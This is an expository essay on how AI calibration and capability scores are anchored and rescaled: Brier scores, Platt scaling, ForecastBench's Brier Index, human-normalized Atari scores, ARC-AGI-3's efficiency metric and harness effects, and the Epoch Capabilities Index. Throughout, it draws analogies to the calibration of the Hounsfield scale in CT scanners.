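The Brier score uses each answer separately. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right answer given at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The average is 0.21 for the answers at 0.9 and 0.25 for those at 0.6, so the model's Brier score is 0.23.

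A model that gave a confidence of 0.65 to every answer would have an ECE of zero, because 130 of its 200 answers, or 65 percent, are right. But readers couldn't use its confidence scores to decide which answers to trust. The blog A Smart Bear makes the same point about a place where it rains on 30 percent of days. A forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every day has no calibration error over the year, but the forecasts don't help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

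The Brier score of the constant 0.65 is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, slightly better than the model's 0.23. The difference between them has two parts:

0.2300 = 0.2275 − 0.0100 + 0.0125

The model gains 0.0100 by separating questions it gets right 75 percent of the time from those it gets right 55 percent of the time. It loses 0.0125, the average squared gap in the table, because its confidence is too high. The loss is larger, so the model's confidence is worse than the base rate even though it contains information the base rate lacks.

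The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they believe. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains that it is strictly proper, meaning the expected score is best only when the predictions equal the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property, as the constant forecast shows.

Both measures depend on the questions as well as the model. A model that always states 90 percent confidence has an ECE of zero on questions it gets right 90 percent of the time and 0.30 on harder questions it gets right 60 percent of the time. A published calibration error therefore means little without the question set and the model's accuracy on it.

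### Why new labels correct nothing

One could put confidence on a scale that looks like Hounsfield's. Let even odds be 0 and certainty 1000:

C = 1000 × (p − 0.5) / 0.5

On the new scale, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 800 and 0.6 becomes 200. The model is as overconfident as before, because its answers at 800 are right 75 percent of the time, which is 500 on the scale, and its answers at 200 are right 55 percent of the time, which is 100.

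The Hounsfield formula can correct a scanner because it uses that scanner's own readings of water and air. The confidence formula uses 0.5 and 1 for every model instead of measurements of each one, so it can't account for differences between models' confidence. Correcting a model's confidence requires data on how often the model was right.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling makes such a correction. It works with the logarithm of the odds, called the logit:

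logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Even odds have a logit of 0. A confidence of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1, has a logit of 2.197. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so they can be shifted and stretched without producing a probability above 1 or below 0. Platt scaling applies one shift and one stretch to all of them:

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b

The two unknowns, a and b, correspond to the stretch and shift between CT scanners. In the example, answers at 0.9 should read 0.75 and answers at 0.6 should read 0.55. This gives two equations:

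1.099 = 2.197a + b

0.201 = 0.405a + b

Subtracting gives a = 0.898 / 1.792, or about 0.5, and b is then about 0. Halving a logit takes the square root of the odds, so odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, and a stated confidence of 0.99 becomes about 0.91. The corrected model has a Brier score of 0.2175 on the original 200 questions and now beats the base rate.

In practice, people fit a and b to many past answers instead of solving for them from two groups. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that adjusts only the slope. It divides the logits by a number called the temperature, which would be 2 in this example. Because it has no shift, it leaves a probability of 50 percent unchanged, even if the events given that probability happen 30 percent of the time.

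Platt scaling relies on the model's errors being a shift and a stretch in log-odds, which a third group of answers can test. Suppose the model also gives some answers a confidence of 0.8, which the correction changes to 0.67. If 85 percent of those answers are right, a straight line in log-odds does not describe the model's errors, and adjusting a and b can only redistribute the misfit among the groups.

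Platt scaling also cannot add information. When a is positive, it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence. If a model assigns 95 percent to every answer, Platt scaling can only replace that figure with the base rate of correct answers.

Platt scaling can change which of two closely matched forecasters scores better. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a comparison in which a language model beat a crowd of human forecasters only after researchers applied Platt scaling to the model's forecasts. They did not apply the same correction to the crowd's forecasts, so the result does not show that the model had better information.

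### Skill scores and the choice of zero

A Brier score of 0.08 sounds good, but it is hard to judge without knowing how predictable the events were. A skill score compares it with the score of a simple reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the reference)

The Brier skill score has two anchors, 0 for a reference forecast and 1 for a perfect one. The reference usually forecasts the base rate every time. If the event happens half the time, always forecasting 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a model with a Brier score of 0.08 has a skill score of 0.68. If the event happens 10 percent of the time, always forecasting 10 percent gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the same Brier score of 0.08 gives a skill score of only 0.11.

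The reference forecast, which sets the zero of the skill score, varies with the base rate of the questions, while the perfect forecast stays the same. Two laboratories that both report a skill of 0.4 have therefore used different zeros if their questions have different base rates, whereas hospitals all use water as the zero of the Hounsfield scale. The skill score is useful for deciding whether a model improves on the base rate for a given set of questions, but less useful for comparing scores between sets.

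The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the forecasting test ForecastBench, chose anchors that do not depend on the base rate. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On the index, always forecasting 50 percent scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100. When the index was introduced in March 2026, the test's human experts had a Brier score of 0.086 and an index score of 70.6, while the best AI systems had 0.103 and 67.9.

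Two fixed points determine the values between them only if the shape of the scale is also fixed. A straight-line scale, 100 − 200 × Brier score, has the same two anchors as the index but would put the human experts at 82.8 instead of 70.6. The choice of shape also affected when Kučinskas and colleagues forecast that AI would match the experts. Extending past progress in a straight line gave them March 2027 using Brier scores and May 2027 using the index. They said they had no strong evidence for preferring either line.

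Taking the square root also removes the guarantee that honest forecasts get the best expected score. The original post said otherwise, and its writers corrected it after readers objected. On a single question, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a better index by forecasting 100 percent. The problem almost disappears with many independent questions, and ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds.

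### Dice as distilled water

For confidence, the nearest equivalent of distilled water is an event whose probability follows from its setup, such as the roll of a fair die. Each face has a probability of 1/6, anyone can reproduce the test, and the correct answer never changes. A known probability also lets us check a single reading. A model that gives a 70 percent chance of rolling a four is certainly wrong, whereas a single rainy day can't show whether a 70 percent chance of rain was the right figure.

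*Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model on ten random tasks, including rolling a die, flipping a coin and picking a card, with five samples for each of two wordings. Every reply was a possible outcome, but both models rolled a four every time and every coin came up heads. GPT-4.1 gave its die roll an average token probability of 0.96, when the correct probability is 0.167. Telling it that the die was fair lowered the average only to 0.924.

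A prompt to roll a die tests only whether the model can imitate chance, so these figures probably do not mean that GPT-4.1 would bet heavily on a four. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats producing random outcomes and having justified confidence in a claim as separate forms of calibration. It describes experiments in which models could repeat that a coin had a 70 percent chance of heads, but their token probabilities did not match that figure.

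Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to draw random numbers from 24 families of probability distributions and tested them on 12 other families. After training, the distance between the distribution of the models' numbers and the correct distribution was typically two to four times smaller. The models also gave more varied replies to requests such as naming a random city, though some became worse at arithmetic. The researchers did not test whether the models' confidence in factual answers improved, and they say they use "calibration" in a different sense.

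Asking a model for a probability is closer to how people use its confidence. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) built 1,000 small imaginary populations for which they could calculate exact probabilities. One had four groups, with 67, 85, 9 and 79 members. The probability of a piece of evidence was 0.5, 0.9, 1 and 0.5 in those groups, respectively. Multiplying each group's size by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5. The event was that a member drawn at random came from one of the first two groups, so its probability given the evidence was (33.5 + 76.5) / 158.5, or 0.694.

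Chen and Li put this question to Jev, a commercial decision service, in two equivalent forms. Jev gave a probability of 0.84 when they asked about the event directly and 0.97 when they offered it as one of two options. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and declining to answer as a loss of 0.10, answering is justified only at a confidence of 0.90 or more. This rule leads to declining at 0.84 and to answering at 0.97, where the expected loss is 0.306. Across the 1,000 populations, the form of the question changed the decision 32.8 percent of the time.

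Good results on one kind of known-probability problem did not guarantee good results on another. Kev, a small open model that Chen and Li also tested, was more accurate than Jev overall, but each was better in four of the eight kinds of problem. Kev's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to about 1.5 on average, instead of 1. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on probability exercises and found an average accuracy of 0.96 on standard problems but 0.59 on counterintuitive ones. Performance fell by more than 20 percent when well-known problems were disguised.

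If accuracy carries over this poorly among probability problems, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to questions of fact. A prompt about a die contains everything the model needs, whereas the uncertainty in a history question comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which it may not detect. A model could assign exactly 1/6 to every face of a die and still assign 99 percent probability to a false date. Dice are as available and stable a reference as water, but they may not be commutable with the questions people ask.

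### Calibration on real events

A model may have seen the answers to a factual test in training, a problem that questions about the future avoid. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on future events. All the questions closed after October 1, 2025, the latest date covered by the models' training data. Nel asked each model for an answer and the probability that the outcome would be "yes".

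Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, 0.120, but its probabilities were too extreme at both ends. It gave 20 events a probability above 0.9, averaging 0.946, and 70 percent of them happened. It gave 36 events a probability below 0.1, averaging 0.054, and 19 percent of them happened.

A Platt correction through these two groups has a slope of about 0.40 and a shift of about −0.29. It lowers an average forecast of 0.751 to 0.54, which matches the 54 percent of those events that happened. But it also lowers 0.641 to 0.49, while 72 percent of the 29 events in that group happened. Chance can account for part of that miss because the group is small. The correction itself is based on two groups of only 20 and 36, which is a reason not to trust it.

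Nel reports a much larger calibration error for GPT-5.2, 0.395, but this figure is probably misleading. The model gave a number above 50 percent on 299 of the 300 questions. If these numbers had been probabilities of "yes", the model should have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40 percent of the time, because 40 percent of the outcomes were "yes", but it was right 65.3 percent of the time. It seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose, and some of the other models may have done the same on some questions.

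Comparing average confidence in the chosen answer with accuracy is fairer. GPT-5.2 averaged 80.1 percent confidence and was still overconfident by about 15 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 73.8 percent confidence and was right 69.3 percent of the time. Its skill score against the 40 percent base rate was only 0.057. The other four models had negative skill scores, though the confusion over the prompt makes those hard to interpret.

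### What happens when the questions change

A model's calibration error on one set of questions can be a poor predictor of its error on another. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) tested five models on six sets of problems. Two small Qwen3 models had calibration errors of 0.03 or less on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and about 0.20 to 0.22 on harder mathematics. The average error over all 30 combinations of model and problem set was 0.391. Larger models were only slightly better calibrated than smaller ones. Model family made more difference, with Qwen models averaging 0.275 and LLaMA models 0.565.

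Changing the language can have a similar effect. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated and token confidence in seven models on multiple-choice exam questions. In English, the two measures had about the same calibration error. In African languages, the error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token confidence, a difference that testing only in English would have missed.

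Training can reduce calibration error on unfamiliar questions without closing the gap with familiar ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a training method called CalibSFT. One measure in the paper averages the confidence stated in repeated answers that agree. On that measure, CalibSFT cut the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those used in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on other questions. The trained models were still slightly worse calibrated on the unfamiliar questions than the untrained models had been on the familiar ones.

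A CT technician can recalibrate a scanner after changing a setting by scanning water again, but to recalibrate a model for a new subject, language or prompt, someone has to collect new questions and find out the answers. When outcomes take years to arrive, the only correction available may be one fitted to older questions, and these experiments give little assurance that it will work on the new ones.

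### ForecastBench and its human reference

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions about the future. Half come from data series such as stock prices, and half from prediction platforms, where people's forecasts or trades produce a crowd estimate or market price. The test uses Brier scores, which reward both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so a good score can't be attributed to calibration alone.

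AI systems have quickly caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for current information. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which is no evidence of a difference in either direction.

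The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty and acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had many questions, little time and no teams. *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July report, objects to comparing improving machines with "a frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute's own caveats support much of the criticism.

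Even a frozen baseline can move on the published scale. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data and code, explains how this happens for questions from prediction platforms. The benchmark subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. It then adds back C, the average Brier score of market prices over all such questions, and converts the result to the Brier Index:

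index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

The superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173, meaning they did slightly better than the market. Their index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because harder questions had raised C from about 0.056 to about 0.077. Their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. Comparing an AI system's August index with the superforecasters' April index would therefore have included a 4.7-point difference that came entirely from the scale.

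The market price is also a more informative zero point than a coin toss. Always forecasting 50 percent scores 50. Entrants could see a price from ten days before the forecasts were due, and by Dominus's calculation, copying it would have scored 70.93 in August. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running so many tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

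Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the frozen baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer round.

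*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of questions. One example is a conditional question about how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, there will be no outcome to check the forecast against.

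## Game scores measured between random play and a human player

The human-normalized score, which researchers used in the 2010s for AI systems trained on video games, is the closest formal match in AI to the Hounsfield scale. It sets random play at 0, where the Hounsfield scale puts water, and a human player's score at 100. ForecastBench, by contrast, scores people and AI systems separately and then compares the results.

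In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, described the deep Q-network (DQN), a program from Google DeepMind that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600 console from the screen image and the score. These games award points very differently. A person might score 30 in Breakout and 29,000 in Atlantis, so an average of raw scores would mostly reflect Atlantis. The DeepMind team therefore converted each score to a percentage:

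normalized score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

### DQN's score in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. According to the original results, which *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints, random play averaged 1.7 points, the human player 31.8 and DQN 401.2. The normalized score is

100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 100 × 399.5 / 30.1 = 1,327 percent

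DQN's lead over random play was about 13 times as large as the human player's. DQN had learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the brick wall and send the ball through it to bounce around behind the wall, destroying many bricks.

If Breakout awarded ten times as many points per brick, all three scores would be ten times as high and the percentage would stay the same. The formula cancels any constant added to a game's points or any factor multiplying them, just as Hounsfield's does for a scanner's readings. But every CT scanner uses the same two reference substances, whereas each game has its own pair of reference scores. The only link between 100 percent in Breakout and 100 percent in Atlantis is that the same person played both games.

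### Random play and the games tester

Random play makes a good zero because anyone can reproduce it with a short program, and fatigue and practice don't affect its scores. The programmer still has to decide how often the program presses a button. Mnih and colleagues chose ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press "fire". When they tried 60 times a second, DQN's normalized score changed by more than 5 percent in only six games, and DQN scored far higher than the human player in all six.

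The human reference is much harder to reproduce. It came from one professional games tester, who practiced each game for about two hours and then played it about 20 times, for up to five minutes at a time, with the sound off. Other laboratories can't use the same tester, and nobody knows how a second one would have scored. If the tester had averaged 60 points in Breakout, DQN's score of 401.2 would have been 685 percent on the normalized scale.

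The starting position also affects the score. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives DQN's Breakout score as 1,327 percent when each game began after a few idle moves, but 1,149 percent when it began from a position taken from human play. The second condition had its own reference scores, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists as 1.6 for random play and 27.9 for the human. The human's raw score was 12 percent lower than in the first condition and DQN's was 24 percent lower, so DQN's percentage fell.

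### World records as the upper reference point

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, kept random play at zero and replaced the tester with the human world record. The record for Breakout was 864 points, which changes DQN's score to

100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (864 − 1.7) = 46 percent

The same DQN score is 13 times the human level when measured against the tester but less than half of it when measured against the record. Rainbow, a later and stronger DeepMind agent, drops even further, from a median of about 200 percent over all the games on the tester's scale to 4.2 percent on the record scale. It beat the record in only two games. After another agent's developers called it superhuman for beating the usual human reference in all 57 games of the standard set, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also argued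 for using world records.

World records give a better idea of how well people can play, but they can be broken, so Toromanoff and colleagues dated their list (July 25, 2019). They found no record for three of their 61 games and had to estimate some scores from other figures, such as the distance driven in a racing game. Seven of the records are 999,999 or 1,000,000 points, probably because the games' counters went no higher.

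Record holders also played for hours, while researchers usually stopped their agents after five or 30 minutes. An agent that never dies in Atlantis scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. Toromanoff and colleagues recommended removing the time limit, along with other changes that made the test harder to exploit, such as randomly repeating the agent's last action. When they retrained and tested Rainbow with most of these changes but kept the 30-minute limit, its median was 2.61 percent instead of the original 4.2 percent. The drop was nearly as large as the difference they found between DQN and Rainbow under the same conditions.

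### Averages, medians and caps

In some games the tester did little better than random play, so the denominator of the formula is tiny. In the basketball game Double Dunk, random play scored −18.6 and the tester −15.5, so each point is worth 32 percentage points, compared with about 3 in Breakout. When games started from positions taken from human play, the gap was only 1.6 points, and DQN's score of −21.6 became −350 percent. One agent in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) scored 16.0, which is 2,000 percent. That result would add 35 percentage points to an average over 57 games.

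Toromanoff and colleagues calculated that, on the tester's scale, the world records have a median of about 4,400 percent and an average of about 99,300 percent. Based on their table of scores, Video Pinball alone accounts for roughly 85 percent of that average. The tester beat random play by only 1,947 points in that game, but the record is 89 million points, or about 4.6 million percent. Without Video Pinball, the average would be about 14,700 percent.

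DQN's results in 11 of the original games ranged from 7 percent in Asteroids to 1,327 percent in Breakout, so how they are summarized matters greatly.

| Summary of the 11 games | DQN's score |
|---|---|
| Average | 223% |
| Average without Breakout | 112% |
| Median | 68% |
| Average with each game capped at 100% | 64% |

DQN looks more than twice as good as the tester by the plain average, but the tester beat it in seven of the 11 games. The median and the capped average give a fairer impression, but both discard information. DQN could have fallen to zero in its five worst games without changing the median. It could also have lost more than nine-tenths of its Breakout points without changing the capped average. Toromanoff and colleagues preferred the median. When they reported averages, they capped scores at 200 percent of the record in games that an agent could play forever, since those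 scores would otherwise be infinite.

### Human play in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, uses a newer version of the same idea. Each game, or environment, is a grid of colored cells with several levels. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores each completed level by comparing the number of actions an AI agent took, a, with a human reference number, h:

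level score = (h / a)²

If the human reference for a level is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. An agent that takes fewer than 10 can score up to 115 percent for the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time an agent spends thinking does not affect its score.

Later levels carry more weight. In an environment with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15. If an agent matches the human number of actions on levels 1 to 3, takes twice as many on level 4 and fails level 5, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47 percent. An environment score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the overall score is the average over environments.

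The formula does not include random play. A score of zero means completing no levels, and the designers made sure random play would score close to that. After the deliberately easy first level, they rejected any level that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. Human play therefore sets only the unit of the scale. Because the formula squares efficiency, an agent that scores 50 percent is not twice as efficient as one that scores 25 percent. If each agent took the same multiple of the human number of actions on every level, the agent scoring 50 percent would need about 1.4 times as many actions as the human, and the agent scoring 25 percent would need twice as many.

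The foundation got its human numbers by testing members of the public in San Francisco, about ten for each environment, who had not seen the games before. For each level, h is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. This reference is more reliable than one based on a single games tester, but it can still depend on very few people. In one public environment, only two of 14 players finished every level, so those two set the reference for the last level. In *momom2's shortform*, a pseudonymous critic adds that the human number may be close to the best possible in some environments and far from it in others.

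At launch, the reference was the second-best player, but in April 2026 the foundation switched to the middle player and raised the cap on each level's score from 100 to 115 percent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a lucky early choice in at least one level could make the old reference unfairly hard to match. If the second-best player took 8 actions and the middle player took 10, an agent's score for finishing the level in 20 would rise from 16 to 25 percent. Across the whole benchmark, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

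At launch, the foundation reported that humans could solve every environment, while the strongest AI models scored under 1 percent. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. But the human result means that at least two people finished each environment, whereas the AI figure is an efficiency score. In the 25 public environments, people completed the environment in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official results. The gap between people and AI was still very large in March 2026, though smaller than it appears from the launch figures.

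### One model with two scores

The best official score rose to 30.2 percent in July 2026, when ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that model's result. The same month, OpenAI showed that scores depend heavily on the test setup. The official software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with no change to the model.

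ARC Prize now uses two setups. The Standard setup carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter setup preserves the model's own reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives scores for both setups at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

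| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 percentage points to the model's score in the Standard setup but almost nothing in the Provider Adapter, where the score was already near the top of the scale. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent without mentioning that the scores came from different setups.

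The gap persisted in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, but with a provider adapter, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3 percent on the Standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the Standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Claude is therefore ahead on the Standard setup, although comparing GPT's 100 with Claude's 79 would suggest the opposite.

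Switching setups in ARC-AGI-3 is like changing the tube voltage in CT without measuring the reference again. The agent's number of actions changes while the human number stays the same, so the setup's full effect remains in the model's score. The human players could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, which the original official setup did not allow the models to do.

It isn't obvious which setup is fairer. In *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize told The Decoder that a standardized setup without provider-specific settings ensures fair comparisons. OpenAI replies that its customers use the settings ARC Prize left out. The same software can also limit one model more than another. A provider's own settings probably better reflect what its customers will get, but then each model is tested under slightly different conditions.

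Purpose-built systems make it even harder to separate the model's contribution from the setup's. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model, compressed to run on a single graphics card, that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and save confirmed rules in files. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so the score is a better measure of the whole system than of the model.

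One possible correction is to run a reference model through both setups and adjust other models' scores by the change in its score. This works only if the change in setup affects their scores in the same way. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent without specifying the setup. If that score comes from an adapted setup, Claude gained about 19 percentage points from the change and GPT-6.2 Astra gained about 30. The benchmark's 100 percent ceiling limits both gains, but adding GPT's gain to Claude's score in the other setup would still put Claude at about 109 percent.

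## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a scale pinned to two AI models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each AI model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, publishes the index. It fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released by Anthropic in June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (released by OpenAI in August 2025).

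A single benchmark is a poor way to compare models released years apart. Strong models soon get nearly everything right on an easy benchmark, and weak models all score close to zero on a hard one. Combining easy and hard benchmarks gives a scale that covers a wider range of ability, but only if we can work out how the benchmarks relate.

### How the index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical method behind the index. It gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b on the same scale and a slope α_b. The expected score is

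score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It is the link function of the index, the curve that turns a gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model one unit below it 27 percent.

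The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. To raise its expected score from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

The formula lets us compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50 percent on the easy one, and model B scores 73 percent, so B is one unit above A. On the hard benchmark, B scores 12 percent and model C scores 50 percent, so C is two units above B and therefore three above A.

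Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores, since those do little to connect the benchmarks. The computer looked for the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81 percent of the variation on average.

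The public index now uses a Bayesian version of the method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

### The shift and stretch that scores cannot settle

No number of scores can fix the zero or the unit of this scale. The expected score depends only on the product of the slope and the gap between capability and difficulty. Someone could multiply every capability and difficulty by s, add t to each, and divide every slope by s without changing a single prediction:

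(α_b / s) × [(s·C_m + t) − (s·D_b + t)] = α_b × (C_m − D_b)

For example, a capability of 3, a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1 predict a score of 73 percent. So do a capability of 160, a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.05.

The Hounsfield formula removes the same two unknowns, a shift and a stretch, from a scanner's readings. The 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes make 255 unknown numbers. Ho and colleagues fix two of them and estimate the other 253. They set the difficulty of one benchmark, the commonsense test WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. One benchmark is enough because its difficulty fixes the zero and its slope fixes the unit.

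The index describes a model only by its capability, so a scale that uses models as anchors needs two of them. Ho and colleagues think models are easier to interpret than benchmarks, because many people have used them and can think in terms of "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". Model anchors also correct for shifts in the raw scale. The software behind the public index first works on a scale where the benchmark difficulties add up to zero, so adding a very hard benchmark moves that zero and changes every model's raw value. Rescaling the results to keep the two anchor models at 130 and 150 cancels this change.

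### Converting the paper's values to the public index

The conversion has the same form as the Hounsfield formula:

index = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. The gap of 0.84 corresponds to 20 index points, so one of their units is worth about 24 points. The original GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, gets

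130 + 20 × (1.60 − 1.81) / 0.84 = 125

The public index in December 2025 gave almost the same value. The table below compares the converted figures for eight models with the figures Epoch AI listed that month.

| Model | Capability in the paper | Converted | Public index | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.2 | 106–126 |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
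| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130 | 130 | none |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.2 | 131–139 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.1 | 140–145 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.3 | 140–144 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 146.8 | 144–149 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 | none |

The anchors have no uncertainty range because their values are fixed by definition. Gemini 1.5 Flash from September 2024 has the same score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.00, but with a range of 119 to 132. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability is uncertain too, but fixing its score transfers that uncertainty to the other models' scores.

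The index is an interval scale at best, so a model at 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one at 130. It is more useful to measure differences in gaps, where one gap is the 20 points between the anchors. The highest score in the December 2025 table was 154.0, for Gemini 3 Pro, which is 4 points, or 0.2 gaps, above GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points, or 0.7 gaps, a year since September 2024.

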